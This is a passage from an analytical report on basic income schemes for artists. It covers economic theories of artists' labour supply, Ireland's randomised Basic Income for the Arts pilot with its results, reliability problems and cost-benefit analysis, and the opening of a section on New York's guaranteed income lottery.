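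Their result on arts pay contradicts both versions. When arts pay doubled, artists with both kinds of work spent about six hours a week less on art. Rengers and Madden suggest that the data mix two groups, established artists with regular hours and decent pay, and struggling ones who work long hours for very little. Measurement error may also explain part of the result. Researchers usually calculate hourly pay by dividing earnings by hours, so anyone who overstates her hours will appear to work longer hours for lower pay than she does.

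They also found that an extra hour of work earned about the same inside and outside the arts, although the model requires non-arts work to pay better. One explanation is that there isn't enough paid arts work to fill the week, so artists take other jobs even when the pay is similar. If so, a grant would help a painter, who can paint without a buyer, much more than an actor, who can't perform a play unless a company casts her. Throsby's later paper, *Preferred work patterns of creative artists*, suggests that financial security helps artists get closer to the hours they want, though it can't create more roles for actors.

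Grants may also change what artists make. Cowen and Tabarrok (2000), in *An Economic Theory of Avant-Garde and Popular Art*, model an artist who chooses both her hours and how far to follow her own taste over the market's. Past a certain point, following her own taste lowers her pay. A grant makes the next euro less valuable to her, so she spends more time on art, or makes work she likes better, or both. They cite a survey of over 1,000 American painters in which 70% said they had more than once turned down well-paid commissions they found artistically unfulfilling.

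A fall in grant recipients' sales could mean that they took time off, or that they worked harder on things few people buy. Like a grant, AI may lead artists to make more of the work they want to make. If it mainly lowers the price of work made to please clients, artists give up less income by pleasing themselves. This applies Cowen and Tabarrok's argument to tools that appeared long after they wrote.

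### Does support only create more artists?

These models cover people who are already artists, but a scheme may also affect how many people become artists. Economists disagree about why people do so for such low pay. *Happiness in the arts* (Bille, Fjællegaard, Frey and colleagues, 2013) gives three explanations: people are gambling on becoming stars, they overestimate their chances, or they prefer the work itself. All three can be true at once. A grant looks much less attractive as policy under the first two, since it would pay people to keep pursuing a success that most of them will not reach.

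The French sociologist Pierre-Michel Menger argues that the arts produce a permanent surplus of artists, whatever the artists' motives. In *Les artistes en quantités*, Menger (2010) reports that the number of people in cultural occupations in France grew about four and a half times as fast as the whole workforce between 1982 and 2005. One cause he gives is that nobody can tell in advance which book, film or singer will succeed, so it makes sense for companies to release more than they can sell and see which sell. The other is that companies hire by the project and pay people only while it lasts. This makes the extra releases affordable, but it requires far more people to be available than have work at any one time.

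According to Menger, artists in countries with weak social protection support themselves between projects through second jobs, while elsewhere special unemployment insurance spreads the cost of supporting them. An income scheme would then partly subsidise employers, because a theatre has less reason to offer long contracts if performers can live on benefits between productions. The same payment would also help artists. Menger's earlier survey of research, *Artistic Labor Markets* (2006), counts income from public support among the means by which they manage the risks of their trade.

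Some of the growth in numbers comes from changes in definition. The US census counted about 112,000 designers in 1970 and 338,000 in 1980, but between the two counts it revised which jobs belonged to the category. Menger's argument may also need revising for generative AI. If a company can produce dozens of trial designs with software, it needs fewer illustrators in reserve, and the surplus would come as much from lost demand as from how companies hire.

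Hans Abbing, an economist and artist, argues in *Why are artists poor?* (2002) that subsidies for artists lead to more poverty. So many people are willing to make art for very little, he argues, that extra money attracts more artists until average income is back where it started. Suppose 1,000 artists share a market worth €10 million a year, or €10,000 each. A subsidy of €2 million raises the average to €12,000. If newcomers keep arriving until it returns to €10,000, there will be 1,200 artists living on the low income instead of 1,000.

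His main example is the BKR, a Dutch scheme that ran from 1949 to 1987. Local governments had to buy work from professional visual artists whose income fell below a minimum, provided the work met fairly low standards. The scheme had 200 participants in 1960 and 3,800 in 1983. Enrolment in the fine art departments of Dutch art academies grew 60% faster than the average for technical and vocational courses. This unusual growth stopped around the time the government closed the scheme.

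The participant figures are weak evidence of a growing profession, because existing artists could also have joined. The enrolment figures are stronger evidence, though their timing might also reflect changing fashions among students. Abbing admits that no consistent count of Dutch artists exists for the period and that a conclusive test is impossible.

He also distinguishes a subsidy's direct effect from its effect as a signal. A grant to successful writers hardly changes the number of writers directly. But a well-known scheme can persuade young people, including those who will never receive anything from it, that the state will look after artists. A lottery with 2,000 places could attract far more than 2,000 people into the arts, although low odds of winning should weaken the signal.

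If Abbing is right, income schemes are a poor way to reduce poverty among artists. They could still protect the creative base, since he objects that subsidies keep more people making art. That would depend largely on whether a scheme keeps experienced artists or attracts beginners who leave after a few years.

His argument also applies when the market shrinks. If AI took €3 million out of the €10 million market, average pay would fall to €7,000, and artists would leave until the remaining 700 earned €10,000 again.

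### Evidence that would separate these views

Researchers can test the standard model against Throsby's by running a grant lottery and recording arts, non-arts and total hours. If recipients do less of both kinds of work, the standard model fits better. If they do less non-arts work and more art, Throsby's is closer. Noonan and Woronkowicz report this second pattern among recipients of guaranteed income in New York. Recipients may exaggerate their arts hours to please the funder, so time diaries or records of finished work would make the test more convincing.

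A grant raises arts hours in the strong version of Throsby's model and normally does so in the weak one, so awarding grants by lottery can't distinguish them. Researchers would need a change in non-arts pay that is unrelated to artists' own choices, such as a rise in the minimum wage in one region but not in its neighbour. Artists with café jobs in the first region should make more art if the strong version is right, and may well make less if the weak one is.

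Lotteries cannot test Abbing's claim either, because everyone who enters one is already an artist. Researchers would need to count newcomers before and after a government announces a lasting scheme, using the same definition of an artist throughout, and compare the change with a similar country or art form without a scheme. Abbing would expect art school enrolment and first-time applications to rise while average income stayed flat. Menger's theory concerns employers, so researchers would need to look at the length and pay of contracts after benefits become more generous. They would also have to allow for rules such as France's 507-hour threshold, which gives artists and employers a reason to arrange just enough hours to qualify.

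The studies of pay by Robinson and Montgomery and by Rengers and Madden compare different artists at one point in time. An illustrator who has always earned little may behave differently from one whose income has just halved. To learn how artists respond to a fall in pay, researchers would have to follow the same people for several years and record their earnings from both art and second jobs.

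## Ireland's randomised trial of a basic income for artists

Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts (BIA) pilot, which ran from 2022 to 2026, chose its recipients by lottery. After two years, recipients were spending about 11 hours a week more on their creative practice than the control group, after adjusting for each group's starting point. They were also less likely to have stopped working in the arts, to feel depressed or to go without basic necessities. About half of the difference in hours arose because the control group cut back, so the payment prevented a decline as much as it produced an increase. All of these results rely on participants' own reports to the government department that ran the scheme.

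### Who took part

The pilot began as a response to the pandemic. A government taskforce on the recovery of the arts made a three-year basic income its first recommendation, according to *Overview of the Basic Income for the Arts in Ireland pilot* (2025) by the Basic Income Earth Network, which campaigns for basic income. The first payments went out in October 2022, backdated to August.

Feldkircher and O'Donnell (2024), who worked for the culture department that ran the scheme, describe its design in *Basic Income for the Arts Impact Assessment (First year)*. Applicants had to be adults based in the Republic of Ireland, with a creative practice that met the legal definition of art. They could apply as artists, as creative arts workers such as lighting designers, or as people who had trained in the arts within the past five years. Each applicant supplied two pieces of evidence, such as proof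 of income from art, membership of a professional body or a press review. Two rejected grant applications also counted as evidence of an active practice. Applicants did not have to show financial need. More than 9,000 people applied and 8,206 qualified.

In September 2022 the department drew 2,000 names for the payment and 1,000 for the control group, and replaced anyone who declined. Only 27 people turned down the payment, while 408 turned down a place in the control group, which paid €650 a year for completing two surveys. The department approached about 1,400 people to fill 997 control places, and about 29% refused.

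Artists received €1,413.21 a month, or about €16,900 a year. The state taxed this as self-employment income and counted it when assessing welfare claims, so an artist who had been living on benefits could gain much less than €325 a week. The payment did not rise with prices, and by October 2023 it took €341 to buy what €325 had bought a year earlier. *What happens when you give artists free money?* (Sanders and Piggott, 2026), a comment from King's College London, mistakenly gives the payment as €325 a month, which understates the cost of the results by more than three-quarters.

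Every six months both groups answered the same questionnaire of more than 80 questions about the previous half-year. The department gave them an optional time log to help them remember their hours. In October 2023, 1,985 recipients and 965 members of the control group were still taking part. Sanders and Piggott attribute this very low drop-out to the generous survey payments.

Feldkircher and O'Donnell estimate each effect by difference-in-differences, as the studies of freelance platforms do. In the first year, recipients' non-arts work fell by 2 hours a week, from 8.4 to 6.4, while the control group's rose by 0.7, from 9.6 to 10.3, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 2.7 hours a week.

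### Results after two years

Feldkircher and O'Donnell's two-year assessment (2025) covers the surveys up to October 2024. Its figures in the table come from a summary, Creatives Unite's *Ireland* (2025), on a news site for the European cultural sector. The starting levels come from the first-year report.

| | Recipients, Oct 2022 | Recipients, Oct 2024 | Control group, Oct 2022 | Control group, Oct 2024 |
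|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a week making work | 21.3 | nearly 24 | 21.6 | 19 |
| No arts work in the past six months | 4–5.5% | 4–5.5% | 6% | 13.5% |
| Low pay kept them from arts work | 28% | 17% | 31% | 34% |
| Depressed or downhearted in the past four weeks | 68% | 54% | 75% | 75% |
| Unable to afford two or more basic items | 56% | almost 30% | 57% | about 51% |

The last figure for the control group, 50.7%, is less certain than the others. *The Case for the Basic Income for the Arts* (2025), by the Irish artists' union Praxis, quotes it from the two-year assessment as the rate for all artists in Ireland. It is probably the control group's rate, which was 54% a year earlier.

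Of the 11 extra hours a week that recipients spent on creative practice, about 5.3 went on making work and 2.9 on research and experimentation. In the first year, the rest went on training and administration. Recipients were also 14 percentage points more likely than the control group to have completed a new work in the previous six months, and on average they completed 3.9 more pieces.

The share of recipients doing no arts work stayed between 4% and 5.5%, while the control group's share more than doubled. After adjusting for starting levels, the evaluators estimated that the share of recipients working in the arts was 6 percentage points higher than it would have been without the payment. Doing no arts work is a loose measure of leaving the profession, because someone who does none for six months may still come back to it. The measure also misses emigration, one of the concerns behind the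 scheme, because anyone who moved abroad became ineligible and left the study.

The share of recipients in enforced deprivation fell from 56% to almost 30%, still about twice the 15.7% rate in the general population. The survey used the official Irish measure, which counts people who cannot afford two or more of 11 basic items, such as new clothes, a warm coat or adequate heating. Recipients were 15 percentage points less likely than the control group to have felt depressed or downhearted, and 16 points less likely to have felt anxious.

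Throsby's theory fits these results better than the standard model of labour supply. In the first year, recipients spent almost 8 more hours a week on their practice than the control group, 2.7 fewer hours on non-arts work, and only about one more hour on leisure. In Throsby's model, the cut in non-arts work would account for all the extra time on art, but here it accounts for only about a third. Recipients did only 8.4 hours a week of non-arts work to begin with.

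Sanders and Piggott report that, compared with the control group, recipients earned about €500 a month more from art and €280 less from non-arts work, and received €100 less in benefits. Excluding the basic income payment, they were about €120 a month better off.

### Which effects grew

The effects on time grew with each report, while the effect on spending shrank.

| Difference between recipients and control group | After six months | After one year | After two years |
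|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours on creative practice | +3.5 | almost +8 | +11 |
| Weekly hours making work | +1.4 | +3.8 | +5.3 |
| Completed a new work (percentage points) | +7 | +8 | +14 |
| Number of new works | +5.2 | +3.6 | +3.9 |
| Monthly spending on practice | +€450 | +€550 | +€250 |
| Depressed or downhearted (percentage points) | −10 | −6 | −15 |
| Anxious (percentage points) | −10 | −8 | −16 |

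The six-month figures for creative practice and spending come from Hot Press's *Early research findings of Basic Income for the Arts pilot scheme* (2023). The other figures in that column are calculated from the group averages in the first-year report.

Recipients spent 23.9 hours a week making work in October 2023 and nearly 24 a year later. Their hours had stopped rising, but the payment's estimated effect grew from 3.8 to 5.3 hours because the control group's hours fell from 20.4 to 19. This is what one would expect if the payment let artists keep up their hours while conditions got worse for artists without it.

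The share of the control group who felt depressed or downhearted stayed at about 75%, while the share of recipients fell to 59% after six months, rose to 62% after a year, and then dropped to 54%. Feldkircher and O'Donnell suspected that the weaker results in October 2023 reflected either the season or recipients getting used to the money. The season cannot explain the improvement in the second year, since both surveys took place in October.

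In the first year, 80% of the extra spending went on equipment and materials. It probably fell afterwards because a musician who has bought a new instrument, for example, does not need another the next year. The averages also vary widely because a sculptor's costs are very different from a poet's.

### How the money helped

Jenny Dagg, an independent social researcher, interviewed 52 recipients, including 14 visual artists and eight musicians, to find out how the payment changed their work (Journal of Music, *The impact of the basic income is far-ranging*). Dagg (2025) found in *Basic Income for the Arts in Ireland* that most put the payment towards rent and bills and earned the rest of their income elsewhere. Those who relied on it as their main income were still struggling, and an illness or a sudden bill could put them in serious difficulty.

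Recipients often called the money a buffer. When an actor missed out on a role or a painter failed to sell a picture, the payment supported them while they tried again, so they did not have to take the first job available. One recipient described the biggest change as "Not always feeling I have to leave my career." Some gave up non-arts work altogether, while others set aside two or three days a week for writing or rehearsing and kept a second job on the other days.

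The security also changed what recipients made. They turned down some jobs and chose longer or more ambitious projects, including some they thought might fail. This fits Cowen and Tabarrok's prediction that artists with a grant will follow their own taste more and the market's less. Not all recipients shifted this way, and those who sold commercial work used some of the time to learn techniques for new designs. Some recipients paid collaborators who would otherwise have worked for little or nothing, so part of the money reached other artists.

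Young recipients said they could now commit to longer rental agreements, which kept them close to their contacts and possible work. Some reconsidered plans to emigrate. Older artists valued the sense that the state had recognised their work as a profession. Many recipients used the money for dental care and medical check-ups they had put off, and some saved for the first time.

The payment worked less well for some groups. Parents of young children struggled to find time for art because they could not get affordable childcare. Disabled recipients lost some of their medical and disability support when they accepted the payment, and some had to limit paid work to stay below welfare thresholds. Several people who moved from welfare to the BIA had no income for weeks because their benefits stopped before the first payment arrived.

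Many recipients told only close friends and family that they were receiving the payment. They felt guilty towards artists who had missed out, and some described their relationships with those artists as tense. The department had kept participation anonymous, partly to stop funders and employers from treating recipients differently, but this did not prevent awkwardness among friends.

### What recipients feared when it ended

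The pilot was due to finish in August 2025, three months after Dagg's report came out. Many recipients expected to return to insecure jobs that would leave them little time or energy for art, and worried about losing the progress they had made. In June the government extended the payments to February 2026. It then made the scheme permanent, but it chooses the artists by a new lottery, so nobody in the pilot was guaranteed a place.

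No published survey shows what happened to recipients after payments stopped. In his update of 4 December 2026, Baker counts five evaluation reports and no final one, and those five don't cover the surveys after October 2024. This is the most serious gap in the evidence, because recipients might have used the three years to build careers that could support them, or they might have gone back to their old hours within months.

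In the first-year results, the share of recipients who said they could support themselves through arts work alone rose from 22% to 31%, while the control group's share stayed at about 23%. But the state treated the payment as earnings from self-employment, so some recipients may have counted it as income from art when they answered. Feldkircher and O'Donnell suspect that the payment alone could explain the rise in the first six months. A survey a year after the last payment would show whether more recipients could support themselves through arts work without it.

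### How reliable the answers are

Participants reported their own hours, works and moods, and everyone knew which group they were in. Cash payments have no equivalent of the placebo used to match patients' expectations across the two groups in a drug trial. The first survey also came after the draw, because the survey platform was not ready earlier, so recipients already knew they would get €325 a week when they described their starting point.

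This may have distorted the figures on mood. At that first survey, 68% of recipients had recently felt depressed or downhearted, compared with 75% of the control group. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand draws. Either the news had already cheered recipients up, or the people who agreed to join the control group differed from those who refused. The control group did have higher incomes than recipients, perhaps because applicants in greatest need saw little point in joining for €650 a year. The official effect of 15 points is what remains after subtracting this initial gap, but if the good news caused the gap, the payment's full effect was 21 points. The two groups reported equal anxiety in the first survey, which counts against the idea that the news improved recipients' wellbeing across the board.

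Feldkircher and O'Donnell found that, after one year, the share of recipients naming pandemic restrictions as a barrier to arts work had fallen by 4.9 percentage points relative to the control group, a statistically significant result. The payment probably did not cause this, since it could not lift the restrictions. Recipients started at 23% and the control group at 19%, and both fell to around 1% as the restrictions disappeared. Because unequal starting points can create an apparent effect, estimated effects of a few percentage points in this trial deserve suspicion. The effect on deprivation is much more reliable, since both groups began at almost exactly the same level and ended more than 20 points apart.

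The time figures raise a similar doubt. The questionnaire divided the week into 15 activities, from making art to sleeping. Over the first year, the average total across these activities rose from about 138 to 145 hours for recipients and fell from 143 to 141 for the control group, out of the 168 hours in a week. Recipients' total therefore rose by about eight hours relative to the control group's, which is as much as the whole estimated increase in creative practice. Some of this increase could be real, because people who leave a second job also stop travelling to it, and the survey had no category for commuting to non-arts work. Recipients may also have filled in their hours more fully or rounded their arts hours up.

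Feldkircher and O'Donnell acknowledge that participants might have shaped their answers to keep the scheme going. Both groups had a reason to make the payment look valuable, since recipients had money at stake and members of the control group could hope for a place in a later scheme. But recipients did not report improvements in everything. *Basic Income for the Arts*, the Irish government's press release on the two-year results, confirms that they were no more likely than the control group to apply for arts funding or undertake a residency, and no less likely to do unpaid work. People trying to impress a funder would probably have claimed more residencies. The misreporting would also have to be large to remove the main result. If recipients overstated their time making work by an hour a week and the control group understated theirs by an hour, the effect would still be 3.3 hours a week.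 Tax records could provide a further check on earnings, because every participant had to keep their tax affairs in order.

Disappointment may have affected the control group, whose members had applied for three years of income but were only surveyed. If disappointment had driven their results, the damage should have come early and then faded, but their mood barely changed in two years and their hours fell mainly after the first six months.

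Competition between recipients and the control group is harder to rule out. About one in four eligible applicants received the payment, and recipients spent more on advertising and had more time to meet possible clients. If a recipient wins a mural commission that would otherwise have gone to someone in the control group, the recipients' average rises and the control group's falls, so the measured effect grows even though the country gains no extra mural. Praxis argues for paying every eligible artist partly because choosing a few thousand could make the others worse off.

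The count of new works is the weakest measure of output, and Feldkircher and O'Donnell warn against treating it as a measure of success. Recipients reported an average of 8.2 works in the half-year before the first survey, 13.5 in the next and 9.9 in the one after that. A few prolific people can move the average a long way, since a photographer may finish 50 pictures while a novelist finishes nothing. The share who finished any work is steadier, but the estimated effect on it depends on the method. When Feldkircher and O'Donnell adjusted the first-year figures for education, gender, experience, disability and caring responsibilities, the effect fell from 7.7 to 4.7 percentage points and was only weakly significant. Dagg's interviewees said that the quality of their work had improved, but no outside judge compared it with the control group's.

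Neither the first-year nor the two-year assessment found a significant effect on the price of commissions. An artist with a guaranteed €325 a week can refuse badly paid jobs, which should push prices up, or afford to accept them, which should push prices down and partly subsidise the people who hire artists. Recipients' average price fell from €1,151 to €962 in the first year, while the control group's rose from €1,080 to €1,114. Prices vary so much between artists that this difference could easily be due to chance. The data do not rule out a modest subsidy to clients or a modest gain in artists' bargaining power. Because prices did not rise detectably, recipients' higher arts earnings probably came from more paid work.

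Sanders and Piggott admire the trial's rigour but note that it left out outcomes including education, homelessness and use of health services. Data on health service use would have been useful, since recipients described getting medical care they had postponed, and health records would not depend on people's memories.

### Whether AI caused the control group's decline

The trial coincided with the spread of generative AI. Its first survey opened on 14 October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over the next two years the control group, who did not receive the basic income, spent fewer hours making work, and the share doing no arts work more than doubled. The trial cannot show how much of this decline, if any, AI caused.

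The lottery decided who received money, but competition from AI reached both groups at the same time. Comparing the groups shows the payment's effect under the conditions of those years, but it cannot separate the effects of AI from those of inflation, high energy prices, rising rents or a shortage of studios. One member of the control group blamed a lack of space and money.

The department fixed the questionnaire's wording in 2022 so that answers would be comparable over time. Participants who said they had been unable to work in the arts could give the reason as a lack of suitable jobs or clients, low pay, illness, pandemic restrictions, caring responsibilities or other reasons, but the list did not include AI. An illustrator whose clients had switched to an image generator would have had to choose a lack of clients, low pay or "other".

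The first-year answers show little sign of falling demand. The share of the control group who named a lack of jobs or clients fell from 39.2% to 37.6% between October 2022 and October 2023, and their average commission price rose slightly. Irish artists may have been less exposed than freelancers on online platforms because they depended more on grants, galleries and local contacts. The eligibility rules also played a part. Praxis complains that they left out designers and craftspeople, and graphic design is a trade in which clients have cut back.

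Researchers could look for an effect of AI by comparing art forms, because the department recorded each participant's main one. If AI were responsible for the rise in the share of the control group doing no arts work, writers and illustrators should have stopped at a higher rate than dancers. But the groups would be small. If the control group included 150 writers, and the share doing no arts work rose from 6% to 13.5% as it did overall, the number would rise from nine to about 20. A difference between art forms would have to be very large to be distinguished from chance.

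## What Ireland's cost-benefit analysis counted

In September 2025 the Irish government published an estimate that society had received €1.39 for every €1 of public money spent on the BIA pilot. This benefit-cost ratio is the estimated money value of the pilot's benefits divided by its cost. About 80% of the benefits are the money value that the consultancy Alma Economics assigned to recipients' greater life satisfaction. The state recovered only about 37 cents of each euro it spent, mostly by taxing the payment. The ratio is therefore decent evidence that the money benefited artists, but it is no evidence that the pilot paid for itself.

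### How the ratio is calculated

In its *Request for Services*, Ireland's culture department invited bids for a cost-benefit analysis "with a focus on the monetisation of impacts", so the consultants had to express effects such as better wellbeing in euros. The Department of Culture, Communications and Sport's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million* gives the results year by year, in 2025 prices. The table shows the totals.

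| € million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains in wellbeing | 22.1 | 30.7 | 27.2 | 79.9 |
| Cultural value for audiences | 4.7 | 5.1 | 7.1 | 16.9 |
| Change in income from arts work | +6.3 | +6.6 | +8.9 | +21.8 |
| Change in income from non-arts work | −4.9 | −7.2 | −7.1 | −19.2 |
| Tax on the change in income | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| **Total benefits** | 28.7 | 35.0 | 36.7 | 100.4 |
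| **Net cost to the state** | 22.0 | 21.9 | 20.9 | 72.0 |
| **Benefit-cost ratio** | 1.31 | 1.60 | 1.75 | 1.39 |

The total net cost includes €7.2 million from 2021 and 2022, years to which Alma assigned no benefits. Without those two years the ratio would be 1.55, a better guide to a scheme that is already running. The 2025 figure must include a projection for the last months of the year, because Alma's report came out in September and its 2025 costs cover about 12 months of payments.

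The pilot cost €114.3 million before deductions. Alma subtracted €35.7 million in tax revenue and €6.5 million in welfare savings to reach a net cost of €72.0 million. Recipients were 38 percentage points less likely to receive Jobseeker's payments, the Irish unemployment benefit.

Deducting this €42.2 million from the cost gives a ratio of 1.39. Adding it to the benefits instead would give 1.25 (€142.6 million divided by €114.3 million), though Alma's figures imply a gain of €28.4 million either way. The ratio depends on how this money is counted, which is a good reason not to compare Ireland's with another scheme's unless both use the same method.

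Without the wellbeing gains, the benefits are €20.5 million and the ratio is 0.28. Audience value makes up most of those benefits, because the lost non-arts income almost cancels out the gain in arts income. For the ratio to stay above 1, the wellbeing gains have to be worth at least €51.6 million, about 65% of Alma's figure.

### What the state got back

Many people have read the €1.39 as a profit. Callaghan (2026), in *Supporting our artists can really benefit all of society*, urges Scotland to copy a scheme that "generated €30 million more than it cost to run". The Green Party (2025), which started the pilot while in government, called the result a "positive return on investment for the State". Novara Media's *Ireland's Basic Income for Artists Has Been a Runaway Success* (2025) describes the €1.39 as value returned to the Irish economy.

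The €30 million figure is Alma's €28.4 million, rounded up. It is mainly a monetary value placed on recipients' improved wellbeing, not cash. The state paid out €114.3 million and got back €42.2 million in tax and lower welfare spending.

Little of that tax came from new economic activity. Recipients' earnings from arts and non-arts work rose by only €2.6 million in three years, and Alma estimated the tax on that increase at €0.9 million. Nearly all of the other €34.8 million must be tax on the basic income or on what recipients bought with it. The state was mostly taking back part of its own payment, which lowers the scheme's net cost but would happen under any taxable payment, whatever recipients did with their time.

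### Putting a price on wellbeing

Alma based the wellbeing gains on life satisfaction, which the trial's surveys measured on a scale of 1 to 10. Economists who use this approach multiply the average gain in points by the number of people, the number of years and a fixed price per point. The price is meant to reflect how much extra income would raise a typical person's satisfaction by one point.

The announcement of the results does not give the value Alma put on a point of life satisfaction, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. The wellbeing gains for 2023 come to about €11,000 per recipient. After a year on the scheme, recipients' life satisfaction was more than half a point above the control group's, according to Social Justice Ireland's *Basic Income for Artists*. Alma therefore valued each point at no more than about €22,000 a year. The UK Treasury recommends £13,000 per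 point in 2019 prices, which is very roughly €19,000 in 2025 money, so Alma's value appears to be ordinary for this kind of analysis.

The result is still sensitive to the price per point. At three-quarters of Alma's price, the ratio would fall to 1.12. The trial's reliance on self-reports also matters more here, because one survey question accounts for most of the benefits.

Alma's calculation also stops at the end of 2025. It therefore leaves out any sharp fall in recipients' satisfaction when the payments ended in February 2026, which many of them feared, and any lasting gain for artists who had used the three years to establish themselves.

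### What audiences gained

The €16.9 million for audiences is based on willingness to pay, the most that people would give for something. Researchers can ask people, for instance, how much extra tax they would accept to keep a theatre open, or infer the amount from the time and money they spend on going. Concerts and exhibitions are often free or subsidised, so ticket sales alone would understate their value. But people tend to name higher sums in surveys than they pay in practice.

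The total comes to about €2,800 a year per recipient. If a visit to an exhibition or concert is worth €10 more to the visitor than it costs, each recipient would have to attract about 280 extra visits a year, and these would have to add to the number of visits nationwide. People who would otherwise have gone to another musician's concert gain much less than €10 each from going to a recipient's.

This is the only part of the calculation that values the art itself for people other than the artist, and it probably misses a lot. A novel that a recipient finished in 2025 might find most of its readers in the 2030s, but Alma's table counts nothing after 2025. If only a handful of works last that long, though, three years of surveys could hardly identify them.

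### Recipients' earnings

The published figures for arts income are inconsistent. The department states that recipients earned over €500 a month more from art, but the €21.8 million in the table works out at €303 a month for each of 2,000 recipients over three years. Even in 2025, the best year, it was €370. The other monthly figures are much closer. In the table, non-arts income fell by €267 a month, compared with a stated €280, and welfare payments fell by €90, compared with a stated €100.

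Neither the costs of making art nor tax explains the gap between €500 and €303. *How Basic Income for the Arts scheme is a win for all*, an analysis on the website of the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ, cites the same study for a rise of €333 a month in recipients' arts spending. If Alma had subtracted that from €500, the result would have been only €167. Taking 35% off €500 for tax gives €325, which is close to €303, but the same deduction would cut the lost non-arts income to about €180, and the table has €267.

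The table's tax line equals 35% of the net change in earnings in all three years. This suggests the income figures are before tax. If so, Alma counted that tax twice, once as part of artists' income and once as revenue. Removing the double count would lower the ratio only to 1.38.

The gap between €303 and €500 remains unexplained, and it affects whether recipients were better or worse off apart from the basic income. Sanders and Piggott used the stated monthly figures to conclude that recipients were about €120 a month better off. With the table's figures, recipients gained €303 from art but lost €267 from other work and €90 in welfare, so they were about €54 a month worse off. The trial therefore does not clearly show that recipients used the money to build a higher income of their own.

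The benefit-cost ratio depends much less on which figure is right. Using €500 a month would raise the benefits by about €14 million and the ratio to 1.59, or to 0.48 if wellbeing benefits are excluded. If some of the recipients' commissions would otherwise have gone to artists outside the scheme, Irish artists as a whole gained less than either figure suggests.

### Does a cash payment cost society anything?

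Building a road uses up labour and concrete that could have made something else, but a cash payment uses up very little. It moves €325 from taxpayers to an artist. Economists therefore often leave such payments out of the cost to society and count only the expense of running the scheme, the work people stop doing because of it, and the harm done when the taxes that fund it discourage some work and investment.

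Under this approach most of the wellbeing gain must also be excluded, because it is largely the benefit of having the money. That leaves €20.5 million from audiences, earnings and tax. In 2025 the pilot cost about €1.4 million more than the payments to 2,000 artists, including the control group's survey fees, so three years of running costs would come to roughly €4 million. The economic harm from raising the €72.0 million in tax is harder to estimate. At 10 cents per euro, the harm is €7.2 million and the pilot comes out about €9 million ahead. At 30 cents, it is €21.6 million and the pilot loses about €5 million. On this view the pilot roughly broke even, and it moved money to people who were often poor.

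Alma took a different but also defensible approach, counting the payment as a cost and what recipients gained from it as a benefit. The ratio then depends on whether a euro is worth more to an artist than to the taxpayer who provides it. Alma's figures imply that it is, with €72.0 million of net spending producing €79.9 million of wellbeing, or €1.11 per euro. This is plausible because people on low incomes usually benefit more from an extra euro, and more than half of recipients were in enforced deprivation when the pilot began.

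The argument behind four-fifths of the benefits would also apply to 2,000 equally poor cleaners or carers. Those benefits therefore support giving money to people who have little, but only weakly support choosing artists. Artists might gain more than others from the same payment if it lets them spend more time on work they love, as Throsby's model implies. Testing that would require a second trial with people who aren't artists, which the Irish pilot did not include.

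Tim Worstall criticizes the ratio in *That Irish basic income for artists did not work, no*, published by the Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank. He compares the €16.9 million of audience value with the €72 million net cost and concludes that the scheme made a loss. He argues that the wellbeing gain shows only that "People who received free money enjoyed receiving free money."

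He is right that the art produced during the pilot, as Alma valued it, was worth far less than the scheme cost. But his comparison is flawed because it counts the €72 million cost to taxpayers and gives no value to the money artists received. A comparison that leaves out the recipients' gain should also leave out most of the cost.

### The €105 million

The department puts the pilot's cost at €105 million before deductions, which RTÉ calls the "original cost", but the yearly figures add up to €114.3 million. The two totals cannot come from the same calculation, because the net cost is only about €33 million less than €105 million, while the tax and welfare savings come to €42 million.

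The €105 million was most likely the cost of the three-year scheme as first planned. Payments of €325 a week to 2,000 people for three years come to €101.4 million, and running costs would bring the total close to €105 million. The yearly figures run to the end of 2025, four months after the pilot was first due to finish, and those four months cost about €11 million.

Recipients were due payments from August 2022. Five months of payments would have cost about €14 million, but the table lists only €7.1 million for that year. If the missing payments belong in the calculation, and the state taxed them at about the same rate as the others, the ratio would fall to about 1.3.

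### Different artists and a larger scheme

Alma also compared effects by gender, disability, career stage, art form and income, and considered a larger scheme. The department announced this work but did not include the estimates. The €1.39 is an average, and it may hide large differences between groups.

Income probably matters most. A payment of €325 a week should do more for the wellbeing of an artist who cannot heat her home than for one whose partner earns well. But the poorer artist would probably pay less tax on it, so she would cost the state more. Choosing recipients by need would then raise both the benefits and the net cost, and the ratio of benefits to costs might not change much. RTÉ reports that 47% of the 17,000 responses to a public consultation favoured selection by economic need, against 14% for a lottery.

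The benefit-cost ratio can be misleading for disabled artists. When the payment reduces an artist's other welfare benefits, the state saves money, so the net cost falls and the ratio rises. The artist also gains less, but this lowers the ratio only as far as her answer on life satisfaction reflects it.

In a larger scheme, the wellbeing gain per person might hold up, since it comes mainly from having more money. The gains in arts income and audience value probably would not, because more recipients would compete for the same commissions and visitors. A larger scheme could also draw more people into the arts, as Abbing would expect. Sanders and Piggott note that this would change who receives the money and perhaps how well the scheme works.

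The permanent scheme supports 2,000 artists, as the pilot did, and a different 2,000 will replace them after three years. Baker reports that more than 10,000 people applied and that officials had chosen only 1,247 recipients by late November 2026. The other places were on hold pending appeals from applicants whom officials had ruled ineligible. Artists have complained that the conditions are stricter than in the pilot. Eligibility checks may raise running costs, and a different group of artists may respond differently to the money, so the pilot's ratio is only a rough guide even to the permanent scheme.

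## New York's guaranteed income lottery for artists

Creatives Rebuild New York (CRNY) ran the largest American counterpart to the Irish pilot, paying 2,400 low-income artists in New York State $1,000 a month for 18 months. Recipients reported 3.9 more hours of arts work and 2.4 fewer hours of non-arts work a week than applicants who were not selected. They earned about $3,700 a year less from non-arts work, and there is no good evidence that they earned more from art. These figures are less reliable than Ireland's, mainly because more than three-quarters of the control group did not answer the survey.

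### The weighted lottery

Three foundations, led by the Andrew W. Mellon Foundation, put $125 million into Creatives Rebuild New York (CRNY). Some of it paid for a separate programme that employed 300 artists on salaries of $65,000 a year, according to NASAA's *From the Field* (2025), a newsletter for US state arts agencies. The guaranteed income payments came to $43.2 million.

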